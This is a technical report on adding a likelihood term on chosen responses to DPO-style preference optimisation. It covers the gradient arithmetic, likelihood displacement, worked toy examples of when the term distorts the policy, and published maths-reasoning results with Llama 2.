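# Adding a likelihood term on chosen responses to preference optimisation: when it helps and when it distorts the policy

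## Preference pairs, DPO and the added likelihood term

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The best-known method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. Many published recipes add a second loss that raises the chosen response's probability regardless of the rejected one's. Papers call this addition the SFT, NLL, imitation or retention term, and this report calls it the likelihood term. The mixing weight sets how much this term contributes to the total loss.

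### From imitation to comparison

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. This product is usually tiny, so people work with its logarithm, which is negative and equals the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. The model thus defines a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. Researchers call this distribution the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

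Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the policy to imitate example responses. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), −log π(y | x), which falls as the example becomes more probable under the policy. The loss does not mark any other response as worse.

Preference pairs supply that missing information. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt and people pick the better one. Data sampled from the model in training are called on-policy. Many datasets are off-policy, meaning that other models or people wrote the responses, and the model in training might never have produced them.

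Turning picks into a training signal takes some assumption about how people pick. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that only the gap between two scores matters:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probability that a labeller prefers the first response is the sigmoid of the difference between its reward and the second's. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73% and 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves the probability the same, so we can only learn differences in reward from the data.

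Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older approach, fits a separate reward model to the preference pairs, then trains the policy to maximise reward minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the KL divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the policy and a reference policy. The reference policy is a frozen model, usually the SFT checkpoint where training starts, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to it. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because the policy can otherwise collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

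### The DPO loss

DPO removes the reward model with some algebra. For any reward r, the optimal policy for the penalised problem is π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), divided by a factor Z(x) that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β · log-ratio + β · log Z(x), where the log-ratio is the response's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference policy.

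Z(x) is the rescaling constant. It is expensive to estimate, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is a loss on the policy alone, averaged over the pairs, with $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \right)$$

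DPO takes the log of the ratio between the chosen response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy. It subtracts the same quantity for the rejected response and multiplies the difference by β to get the margin. The sigmoid σ turns the margin into a predicted probability that the labeller picks the chosen response, and the loss is the negative log of that probability.

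Training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference policy, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls towards zero as the margin grows. The margin is β times the difference between the two log-ratios, so at β = 0.1 that difference must reach 10 to produce a margin of 1. A small β therefore lets the policy move far from the reference before the loss flattens out.

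### Why people add a likelihood term

Take one invented pair and follow it through some DPO training.

| Response | Tokens | Log-probability under the reference policy | Log-probability after training | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen | 30 | −50 | −54 | −4 |
| Rejected | 20 | −40 | −52 | −12 |

With β = 0.1 the margin is 0.1 × (−4 + 12) = 0.8, and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.37, even though the chosen response is now about 55 times less probable than before. The reference policy does not prevent this, because its log-probabilities are fixed and, like the policy's, enter the loss only through a difference.

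Real training runs show the same pattern. NVIDIA's team observed in the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) that the likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses both dropped consistently while the gap between them widened, even when the chosen responses were of high quality. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Under their definition, it occurs when training reduces the preference loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses in the dataset. The definition also applies to a single pair, such as the one in the table. Lambert's textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* calls it "preference displacement".

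Probabilities sum to one, so any probability the chosen response loses goes to other responses. Whether this displacement does harm depends on which responses gain. Razin and colleagues call the shift benign if those responses are as good as the chosen one, such as a rewording of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In their simplest example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes".

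The obvious remedy is to put the chosen response's probability into the loss directly:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi(y_c \mid x)$$

The combined loss is the DPO loss minus a mixing weight α times the log-probability of the chosen response given the prompt. Since a log-probability is negative, the added term is a positive penalty that grows as the chosen response becomes less likely. The added term does not depend on the rejected response or the reference policy. Setting α to 0 gives plain DPO, while a very large α makes training close to plain SFT on the chosen responses.

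The same α can have very different effects in two papers, depending on whether the likelihood term is divided by the response's length. In the example, training lowered the DPO loss by 0.32 and the chosen log-probability by 4. With α = 1 and no division, the penalty grows by 4, so the combined loss rises. Dividing the term by the response's 30 tokens reduces that growth to 0.13, so the combined loss still falls even though the chosen response has become less likely. The two changes cancel at an α of about 0.08 without the division and 2.4 with it.

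### Where the term came from

Losses that combine a ranking term with a likelihood term slightly predate DPO. In *RRHF* (2023), Yuan, Yuan and colleagues collected several responses to each prompt from different sources and scored each response by its average log-probability per token. Their ranking loss is positive whenever a response with lower reward scores above one with higher reward, and zero once the order is right. They added the ordinary SFT loss on the response with the highest reward, at equal weight. Weighting the ranking loss 10 or 100 times more heavily did worse in their preliminary experiments. With only two responses per prompt, the one with the higher reward is the chosen response, so the added SFT loss is exactly the likelihood term.

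Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, used a ranking loss that asks for a fixed gap δ between the two log-probabilities:

$$L = \max\big(0,\ \delta - \log \pi(y_c \mid x) + \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi(y_{\text{target}} \mid x)$$

Here λ is the mixing weight, and the target does not have to be the chosen response. Zhao and colleagues tried two other targets: the human-written summary from the SFT data and the highest-ranked of the model's own samples. They wanted the term to keep the policy near the SFT model, as a KL penalty would, without holding a second copy of the weights in memory.

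Their summarisation experiments on Reddit posts, with a 770-million-parameter model, suggest that most of the improvement came from comparing preferred and rejected responses. A ranking model ranked the SFT model's summaries above the human-written references 45% of the time. More SFT on the chosen responses from the human feedback raised that to 52%, while SLiC-HF on the same feedback reached 83%. In the best-performing variant, which ranked the model's own samples, switching the target of the likelihood term changed the figure only from 86.2% to 85.5%. Length may explain part of the improvement, since the average summary grew from about 24 words to 41 when SLiC-HF trained directly on the human feedback. However, human raters still preferred a SLiC-HF model to the SFT model when they compared summaries of similar length.

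Neither method has a reference policy in its loss, so the likelihood term partly serves in place of one. DPO already has a reference policy, so the people who added the term to DPO in 2024 needed a different reason. They most often cited the falling probability of chosen responses. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) groups three of these 2024 methods under the label DPO+NLL. All three come from papers that use the initials RPO, each with a different meaning.

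Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, use "RPO" for Regularized Preference Optimization, which is the DPO loss plus a likelihood term. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) use nearly the same loss in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, but their "RPO" stands for *reasoning* preference optimisation, and they repeat the training on fresh samples from the latest model. NVIDIA's RPO, Reward-aware Preference Optimization, changes the preference loss itself. DPO pushes every margin upwards, whereas the reward-aware loss fits the margin to the difference between the two responses' scores from a separate reward model, so the target margin is small when the rejected response is only slightly worse. The follow-up *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the change as a move from which response is better to how much better it is. The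 likelihood term is not part of NVIDIA's definition, but their team added it to both their DPO stage and their reward-aware stage.

| Method | Preference loss | Likelihood term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RPO, Liu and colleagues | DPO | Weight ηβ, not divided by length; the target is a "baseline" distribution, in their experiments the chosen responses |
| Iterative RPO, Pang and colleagues | DPO, repeated on new samples | Weight α, divided by length; on the chosen response |
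| Reward-aware RPO, *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* | Margin fitted to a reward model's gap | A separate addition on the chosen response |

In the first row, the weight is a product that includes β, so changing β in Liu and colleagues' method also changes the strength of the likelihood term. Two other methods have names that are easy to confuse with these. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024), also shortened to RPO, contrasts responses across different prompts, and *RePO* (2025) builds its loss on the ReLU function.

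### Preference accuracy and win rate

Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that a model orders correctly. A pair can be scored by margin, where it counts as correct if the chosen response's log-ratio to the reference policy exceeds the rejected one's, or by log-probability, where it counts as correct if the model gives the chosen response a higher probability. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the first measure reward accuracy and the second ranking accuracy in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*.

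The two measures disagree on the invented pair. It counts as correct by margin, because 0.8 is above zero, but wrong by plain log-probability, because −54 is below −52. The model is still about seven times likelier to produce the rejected response because the reference policy initially favoured that response by 10 units. Chen and colleagues prove that the trained policy orders a pair correctly if the reference policy already does and the DPO loss on the pair is 0.6 or less. Here the loss is well under 0.6, but the reference policy orders the pair wrongly. Length also affects the comparison, because chosen responses tend to be longer and every extra token lowers the summed log-probability. Per token, the chosen response scores higher, at −1.8 against −2.6. Chen and colleagues also report the per-token version but doubt its practical meaning, since it is unclear how anyone would sample from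 a length-normalised distribution.

The gap between the measures is large in released models. Chen and colleagues found that Zephyr-7B-DPO, an open model trained with DPO, correctly ranked 42% of validation pairs from the AlpacaFarm dataset by plain log-probability and 54% by log-probability per token. Perfect optimisation of the DPO objective would have given about 99% by plain log-probability (the median over a range of β). When they fine-tuned several models on the chosen responses alone, ranking accuracy barely changed. This is to be expected, because imitation carries no information about which of two responses is better, and it is a reason not to rely on the likelihood term to improve ranking.

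Win rate is how often a judge, human or machine, prefers the model's own generated answers to a baseline's. Preference accuracy instead compares the model's scores for two fixed texts, and *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that the model may be very unlikely to generate either of them. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the policy was close to the reference policy, but moved in opposite directions once the policy was far from it.

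Win rates are also biased towards longer responses. AlpacaEval 2, a common chat benchmark, therefore reports both raw and length-controlled win rates, while Arena-Hard, another common chat benchmark, applies no length penalty. In *RePO*'s experiments, models trained with CPO, a preference loss that includes a likelihood term, wrote responses about 50% longer than models trained with the other methods. This may explain why CPO sometimes scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard.

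## How the term changes the gradient and the optimum in small examples

The effect of a given mixing weight depends on how the likelihood term's gradient compares with DPO's. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Write m for the margin. For a single pair, the combined loss moves the weights along

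$$-\nabla L = \big(\beta\,\sigma(-m) + \alpha\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_c \mid x) \;-\; \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_r \mid x)$$

The DPO loss is −log σ(m), where m is the margin, and its derivative with respect to m is −σ(−m). The margin rises by β for each unit of chosen log-probability and falls by β for each unit of rejected log-probability. The likelihood term adds α to the upward push on the chosen log-probability only. By the chain rule, training therefore pushes the chosen log-probability up with strength βσ(−m) + α and the rejected one down with strength βσ(−m).

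The factor σ(−m) starts at 0.5 and falls towards zero as the margin m grows, so DPO's update shrinks as the model learns the pair. The likelihood term's weight, α, stays fixed, so that term accounts for a growing share of the total update, as Cho and colleagues point out. Liu and colleagues add that changing β only rescales DPO's update on a pair, whereas the likelihood term also turns the update towards imitating the chosen response.

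Suppose both responses open with the same sentence. The tokens of that sentence have the same log-probabilities in both responses, so they cancel in the margin and DPO gives no signal on them. The likelihood term still trains them, with weight α, so much of its gradient may be unrelated to why one response was preferred.

The two coefficients do not settle whether the chosen response becomes more probable, because both responses depend on the same weights. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and write b for βσ(−m). A small training step changes the chosen log-probability in proportion to

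$$(b+\alpha)\,\lVert g_c\rVert^2 - b\; g_c \cdot g_r$$

With α = 0, a single step makes the chosen response less likely whenever g_c · g_r exceeds ‖g_c‖², because pushing the rejected response down lowers the chosen one by more than the direct push raises it. This effect is called likelihood displacement. If g_c · g_r is 1.5 times ‖g_c‖², α must exceed half of b to prevent it. At β = 0.1, that threshold is 0.025 at the start of training. A smaller α such as 0.005 is enough only once the margin passes about 2.2 and b has shrunk below 0.01.

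### Converting the mixing weights

DPO pushes the chosen log-probability up with strength βσ(−m), where m is the implicit reward margin. With β = 0.1, this strength is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 at the start of training. A likelihood term with α = 1 adds 1 if it uses the summed log-probability, which is 20 times DPO's share. Cho and colleagues describe the imbalance for these settings as at least a factor of 10, which is the ratio if σ(−m) were 1, its upper limit.

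Dividing the term by the response's length instead gives an added strength of 1/200 = 0.005, a tenth of DPO's. This exceeds DPO's strength only when σ(−m) falls below 0.05, which happens above a margin of about 2.9.

Liu and colleagues used both conventions in one paper. In their chat experiments, they summed the term over tokens and set η to 0.005, which their formula multiplies by β. In their maths and coding experiments, they averaged the term over tokens and gave it a coefficient of 0.2. The table converts these coefficients to the same units, assuming that 0.2 is the whole coefficient. The β of 0.1 and the length of 200 tokens are illustrative, not their settings.

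| Printed weight | Likelihood term | Added push on the chosen log-probability | Relative to DPO at the start | Margin at which it overtakes DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α = 1 | Summed | 1 | 20 times | Ahead from the start |
| α = 1 | Divided by length | 0.005 | 1/10 | 2.9 |
| 0.2 | Divided by length | 0.001 | 1/50 | 4.6 |
| η = 0.005, multiplied by β | Summed | 0.0005 | 1/100 | 5.3 |

The reported weights 0.2 and 0.005 differ by a factor of 40, but their effects here differ only by a factor of two. A reported weight is therefore hard to interpret without knowing β, the typical response length, and whether the code sums or averages over tokens.

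Averaging the likelihood term over tokens makes it weakest, relative to DPO, on the longest responses in a dataset. Liu and colleagues averaged to balance the term between short and long responses, and this does equalise their contributions to the likelihood loss. But DPO still sums log-probabilities over tokens. With α = 1, the averaged term is as strong as DPO's initial push on a 20-token answer, but only a fiftieth as strong on a 1,000-token answer.

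### One label and three responses

Even a tiny α can determine where training ends up if the DPO loss alone does not. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has no prompt and three possible responses, a, b and c. Their true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The dataset contains a single label, that a beats b.

Since the reference policy treats a and b alike, the DPO loss reduces to

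$$L_{\text{DPO}} = \log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(a)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The preference loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever π(b) = 0 and π(a) > 0, however the probability is split between a and c. Liu and colleagues give (0.5, 0, 0.5) as one such solution, in which the model produces the worst response, c, half the time. Adding −α log π(a) leaves (1, 0, 0) as the only minimum, because the new term is zero only when π(a) = 1, where the preference loss is also zero.

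This holds for every positive α. A larger weight gets the policy to the same optimum sooner. Cho and colleagues plotted the combined loss for one noiseless pair at four values of α. At 0.01 and 0.1 the surface looked like plain DPO's, at 1 it sloped clearly towards the chosen response, and at 10 they judged the pull away from the reference policy to be extreme. The exact minimum is the same in all four plots, so the plots show how strongly each weight steers the policy over a limited amount of training.

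The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, a problem that Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. Among policies with the same difference, the likelihood term favours the one that gives the two responses the highest total probability. With an unrestricted policy, any positive α therefore drives every unlabelled response to zero probability at the optimum, because moving that probability to the labelled responses while keeping their ratio fixed improves the likelihood term without changing the DPO loss.

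Although the loss permits (0.5, 0, 0.5), training does not necessarily lead there. Suppose the policy has a separate adjustable score, or logit, for each response, and turns the three logits into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the logits of a and b, so training raises the logit of a, lowers that of b by the same amount and leaves that of c unchanged. Under these updates, c gains probability only while b is more probable than a. Starting from the reference policy with β = 0.1, the probability of c falls from 0.10 to 0.07 by the time the margin is 0.2, and to about 0.0015 at a margin of 1. Even without the added likelihood term, DPO would approach (1, 0, 0).

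For Liu and colleagues' bad outcome to arise from an even start, something else must therefore move probability to c, and shared weights can do this. Cho and colleagues trained a small neural network on four prompts with four responses each, two of them unlabelled. DPO failed to suppress some of the unlabelled responses, whereas DPO with the likelihood term behaved as they intended. In both their toy task and Liu and colleagues' example, every unlabelled response counts as undesirable.

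### The same label when the third response is best

If the rewards change to 0.5 for a, 0 for b and 1 for c, the label "a beats b" is still correct. Suppose the policy starts at the reference policy, (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), which already favours the best response, c, and has an expected reward of 0.85.

The combined loss still has its optimum at (1, 0, 0), where the expected reward is 0.5. The data contains no errors, but raising the probability of a to 1 leaves none for c. The DPO loss alone is equally low at (0.2, 0, 0.8), where the expected reward is 0.9.

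When each response has its own logit, the gradient of log π(a) is 1 − π(a) for a's logit and minus the response's probability for every other logit, which gives (0.9, −0.1, −0.8). The likelihood term therefore pushes down hardest on the response the model already favours. The table shows the first step of training with β = 0.1 and a summed likelihood term at α = 1.

| | a (chosen) | b (rejected) | c (unlabelled, best) |
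| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting probability | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| DPO's push on the logit | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Likelihood term's push on the logit | +0.9 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Change in log-probability from DPO | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Change in log-probability from the likelihood term | +1.46 | +0.46 | −0.24 |

The changes in log-probability are per unit of learning rate, and they differ from the pushes because the probabilities must sum to one. The likelihood term makes b, the rejected response, more probable because it lowers the probability of c so much that some of the freed probability goes to b. DPO's push of −0.05 is far too weak to reverse that. Dividing the term by 200, as length averaging would for a 200-token response, shrinks its effect on b to about +0.002, and b then becomes less probable, as intended.

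The difference persists over many steps. If the same updates continue until a has a probability of 0.43, the combined loss leaves b at 0.11 and c at 0.46, while DPO alone leaves b at 0.01 and c at 0.56. DPO eventually lowers the probability of c too, because raising one logit without limit drives the probability of every other response towards zero. At β = 0.1, the probability of c is about 0.52 when the margin reaches 0.4, and 0.05 when it reaches 1. Because DPO delays the fall in the probability of c, the best response, training that stops early may preserve most of that probability.

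Real language models do not have a separate logit for each response, so raising the probability of the chosen response may also raise the probability of similar ones. The example still shows that the likelihood term is risky when the chosen response is better than the rejected one but worse than what the model would have written anyway.

Guo and colleagues warn that adding supervised signals to DPO may compromise the goals of alignment, and they propose another way to settle the a–c split. They show that the DPO loss, averaged over all possible pairs, separates into two parts. One raises or lowers each response's log-probability according to how often it wins, and the other uses no labels and keeps the policy near the reference policy. Ordinary DPO computes both parts only on the labelled pairs, which leaves the a–c split undetermined.

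Computing the label-free part over all responses restores the missing constraint. At the optimum, if one exists, every unlabelled response has the same ratio of policy to reference probability. Net winners end up above that ratio and net losers below it. A strong unlabelled response therefore keeps its probability relative to other unlabelled ones, whereas the likelihood term would remove them all. Because enumerating every response is infeasible, the practical method groups the unlabelled ones into a single "hyper response" whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled ones.

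### When labellers disagree

The single-label example is unusual because it has no disagreement between labels. When labels are noisy, DPO has a definite optimum even for the labelled pair, and the likelihood term can pull the policy away from it.

Let there be only two responses, a and b, with equal probability under the reference policy. Labellers prefer a 70% of the time, so a is the chosen response in 70% of pairs and b in the other 30%. The likelihood term trains on both. Writing p for π(a) and z for log(p/(1 − p)), the margin of a over b is βz, and the optimum satisfies

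$$\beta\,\big(\sigma(\beta z) - 0.7\big) + \alpha\,\big(\sigma(z) - 0.7\big) = 0$$

The first part is zero when the model's predicted preference, σ(βz), equals 70%. The second is zero when the policy produces response a 70% of the time, since σ(z) = p. The two conditions cannot both hold when β is below 1. Solving the equation at β = 0.1 gives the following optima.

| α | Probability of a | Predicted preference for a | Win rate against the reference policy |
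| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.9998 | 70% | 60.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 67% | 60.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 54% | 57.1% |
| 1 | 0.72 | 52% | 54.4% |

The win rate is how often a labeller prefers the policy's sample to the reference policy's, with a coin toss when the two are identical. A policy that always produces *a* would win 60% of the time, because the reference policy also produces *a* in half the comparisons. At α = 1 the policy keeps less than half of that 10-point improvement over 50%.

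Preference accuracy does not reflect any of these changes. It is 70% on held-out labels in every row, because the model always ranks a above b, both by margin and by plain log-probability. It would stay at 70% even as α grew without limit and π(a) approached 0.70. Preference accuracy therefore gives no reason to choose α = 0.01 over α = 1.

At β = 0.1, DPO's optimum turns odds of 7 to 3 into odds of about 4,800 to 1, because it raises them to the power 1/β, which is 10. This is the correct solution to the penalised reward problem if the Bradley-Terry model holds and the 70% preference rate is accurate. If the rate came from ten comparisons, or if labellers disagreed because they have different tastes, a less extreme policy could be preferable. Liu and colleagues make the first of these arguments formally, treating the likelihood term as a guard against overestimated rewards.

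Dividing the equation by β shows that only the ratio α/β, which Liu and colleagues call η, sets the strength of the likelihood term here. Their value of 0.005 would leave π(a) at 0.9998. A length-averaged term with α = 1 on 200-token responses has a ratio of 0.05 at β = 0.1, which would put π(a) at about 0.9996. Weights this small have almost no effect on a preference that DPO has already determined, but in the three-response example they would still determine what happens to c.

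### When the rejected response has almost vanished

Another argument for the term concerns late training. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) differentiated the loss with respect to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses instead of their logarithms. The "3D" refers to three problems they attribute to DPO: a drastic drop in the rejected response's likelihood, a degradation into merely suppressing that response, and a dispersion of probability to unseen responses.

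In their units DPO's gradient is −βσ(−m)/π(y_c) for the chosen response and βσ(−m)/π(y_r) for the rejected one. As the rejected probability approaches zero, the chosen gradient vanishes while the rejected gradient grows without limit, provided β is below 1. Training then has no direct hold on the chosen response, which may fall along with the rejected one because the two share tokens and patterns. Adding the likelihood term with weight α leaves a chosen gradient of −α/π(y_c) in this limit. The chosen response can therefore keep improving after DPO's push has died away. (The combined loss printed in the paper has the wrong sign on the likelihood term, but the gradient that follows it is correct.)

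Whether the gradient on the rejected response explodes depends on whether it is taken with respect to probability or log-probability. With log-probability, DPO's gradients on the chosen and rejected responses are equal in size throughout training and shrink together. Yan and colleagues themselves find that the gradients on individual token logits are of the same scale for both responses. Under either measure, DPO's gradient on the chosen response shrinks, and the likelihood term's gradient can outlast it.

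At β = 0.1, DPO's push fades slowly as the rejected response becomes less probable. Once the margin is large, the rejected response must become ten billion times less probable to cut the push by a factor of ten. A long response can reach this through small changes per token. Over 200 tokens, it takes an average fall of only 0.115 in log-probability per token.

Yan and colleagues first tested the argument on a small neural network with 4 prompts and 10 responses. Four responses were chosen, four were rejected, and two never appeared in the data. Each chosen or rejected response began with a probability of 0.12. Under DPO, the probabilities of the chosen responses rose at first and then fell, and those of the unseen responses rose. Yan and colleagues trained on the same few pairs for hundreds of epochs, and they say the toy model exaggerates effects that are harder to see in a language model.

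For their language-model experiments, they trained Baichuan2 models with DPO on maths problems, varying the source of each response. The chosen response came from either Baichuan2-33B or the dataset's solutions, and the rejected one from either Baichuan2-33B or a weaker Qwen model. They counted the Baichuan2-33B samples as on-policy for the 13B model too, since the two models share their training data. GPT-4 graded the answers. The table gives the 13B results averaged over two test sets, with the change in log-probability per token during training.

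| Chosen response from | Rejected response from | Full marks | Change, chosen | Change, rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2% | – | – |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 37.1% | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Dataset solution | Baichuan2-33B | 32.9% | +0.05 | −0.31 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen | 28.3% | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| Dataset solution | Qwen | 26.8% | +0.09 | −0.12 |

Yan and colleagues emphasise that the rejected response fell least in the fully on-policy run, which also scored best. However, that was also the only run in which the chosen response became less probable, which complicates their account. The same happened with the 33B model, whose on-policy run again scored highest (47.5%, against 44.5% before training). A falling chosen probability therefore did not indicate poor performance here, and the 13B model could get worse even when that probability rose. The ranking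 of the other runs is less consistent across the two models, since the 33B model did second best with both responses off-policy.

These figures also give a rough estimate of when the likelihood term would have dominated. If both responses had 200 tokens, the average changes at β = 0.1 would imply a margin of about 0.2 in the fully on-policy run and about 7 in the run with dataset solutions against the model's own samples. By the end of training, a length-averaged term with α = 1 would push a ninth as hard as DPO in the on-policy run and about 60 times as hard in the other, so the same recipe could behave like DPO on one dataset and like SFT on another.

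Yan and colleagues propose the likelihood term as a remedy and report promising results in the toy model, but they report no language-model run of DPO with the term added. The closest method they tested is SLiC, whose likelihood term had a weight of 0.1. Once a pair of responses reaches the ranking loss's target gap, only the likelihood term remains active. SLiC earned full marks on 29.3% of the MATH test problems and DPO on 29.9%. When correct answers with incomplete or long-winded working also counted, SLiC scored 38.7% and DPO 37.5%. DPO did better on the second maths test and on writing poems to a strict form.

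## Maths problems with Llama 2: a large gain from the term

The best-known evidence for the likelihood term comes from Pang and colleagues, who used it in 2024 to train Llama-2-70B-Chat, Meta's 2023 chat model, on reasoning problems. The absolute scores are now outdated. Their final model solved 20.8% of the MATH competition problems, while a model a tenth of the size, released by the open-source project RLHFlow in 2025, solved 84.4% of a 500-problem subset. The comparison between training with and without the term remains relevant because people still teach the recipe and later researchers have retested it.

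### The procedure

The main experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems with numerical answers. About 7,500 of the problems are for training.

1. The current model writes 30 solutions to each problem, each consisting of some reasoning and a final answer.
2. A program compares each final answer with the dataset's and sorts the solutions into correct and incorrect. Nothing checks the reasoning.
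3. The dataset's human-written solution joins the correct set, so that no problem lacks a correct solution.
4. The program forms ten pairs per problem, each with a correct solution as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. It skips problems that the model never got wrong. This gives 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.
5. A copy of the current model trains on the pairs with the DPO loss plus α times the likelihood term, divided by the response's length. The current model serves as the reference policy.
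6. The trained copy becomes the current model, and the next round starts with new samples.

Pang and colleagues tried α at 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 in the first round and used 1 for all their experiments. They also tried four values of β and chose 0.1 for GSM8K. With these settings, the likelihood term is about a tenth as strong as DPO at the start of training on a 200-token solution. They trained for up to 5,000 steps of 16 pairs, which is more than one pass through the data, and used held-out problems to choose which checkpoint to keep. In the third and fourth rounds they sampled at a higher temperature, which makes the text more varied, hoping to still get enough wrong answers from a model that now made fewer mistakes.

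### One round with and without the term

They ran the same procedure, with small changes, on MATH and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
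| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the likelihood term, one round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO with the likelihood term, last round | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

In one round, the term added 11.3 points to DPO's accuracy on GSM8K, 2.0 on ARC-Challenge and 5.3 on MATH. SFT alone on the same solutions added a similar 9.6, 2.0 and 4.3 points to the starting model. So the term seems to have given DPO roughly the benefit of SFT, on top of whatever DPO achieved by itself.

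Running SFT before DPO did not give the same benefit as adding the term to the DPO loss. DPO lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 65.2% to 60.3% on GSM8K and from 16.8% to 10.5% on MATH, where it ended below the model's score before either stage. With the term in the loss, a separate SFT stage was unnecessary on GSM8K, since accuracy reached 73.1% whether training started from the chat model or the fine-tuned one.

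Accuracy on GSM8K then rose to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% in the next three rounds. Part of this gain came from resampling rather than from more pairs, since doubling the number of pairs in a single round gave only 74.8%. But Pang and colleagues report no multi-round run without the term, so the rise from 73.1% to 81.6% is evidence for the whole recipe but doesn't isolate the effect of the term.

### What happened to the probabilities

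Pang and colleagues plotted the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected solutions during training. On GSM8K, plain DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen solutions even as the gap between chosen and rejected solutions widened, a pattern called likelihood displacement. The fall was steeper when training started from the fine-tuned model. With the likelihood term added, the log-probability of the chosen solutions rose, and the gap still widened.

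SFT on the chosen solutions raised the probability of the rejected solutions almost as much as that of the chosen ones. Both come from the same model, answer the same problems and share much of their wording, so raising the probability of one tends to raise the other's too. The DPO term counters this by pushing down the probability of the rejected solutions, which may explain why training with the combined loss beat SFT by 7.9 points on GSM8K.

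Displacement explains the curves for ARC-Challenge and MATH less well. On both datasets, the chosen log-probability did not fall noticeably under plain DPO. It barely rose, whereas it rose clearly with the term. Plain DPO still gained 5 points on ARC-Challenge but nothing on MATH, so the term must have done more on MATH than prevent a fall. The gains from SFT suggest that the model also benefited from making correct solutions more probable than they were at the start.

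### Why these data suit the term

The likelihood term does damage when the chosen response is worse than what the model would otherwise have written, as in the three-response example earlier. Step 2 of the procedure largely rules this out. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for any other, so every chosen solution has the highest possible reward. The term may still lower the probability of other correct solutions, which reduces variety but not accuracy.

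Most of the chosen solutions are samples from the model, so raising their probability makes the model do more often what it already does sometimes, without requiring it to copy an unfamiliar style. Pang and colleagues note in their discussion of limitations that both responses in their pairs have reasonably high probability under the model, and that it is unclear whether the term is necessary when the responses come from elsewhere. They also leave open how well the recipe would work on general instructions with no clear best answer.

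The check covers only the final answer, so responses with faulty reasoning can pass it. If a model guesses at random on a four-option question, on average 7 or 8 of its 30 samples will be correct by luck, and the term will then train the model to imitate the reasoning in those samples. Pang and colleagues point out this problem for ARC-Challenge, where they still found a small gain over plain DPO.

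### How much the comparison can support

The paper doesn't report repeated seeds, so it doesn't directly show how much the scores would change on a rerun. Comparing the variants on GSM8K gives a rough idea. Three one-round runs with the term scored between 73.1% and 74.8%, and two without it scored 60.3% and 61.8%. The two groups are at least 11.3 points apart, while scores within each group differ by less than 2 points.

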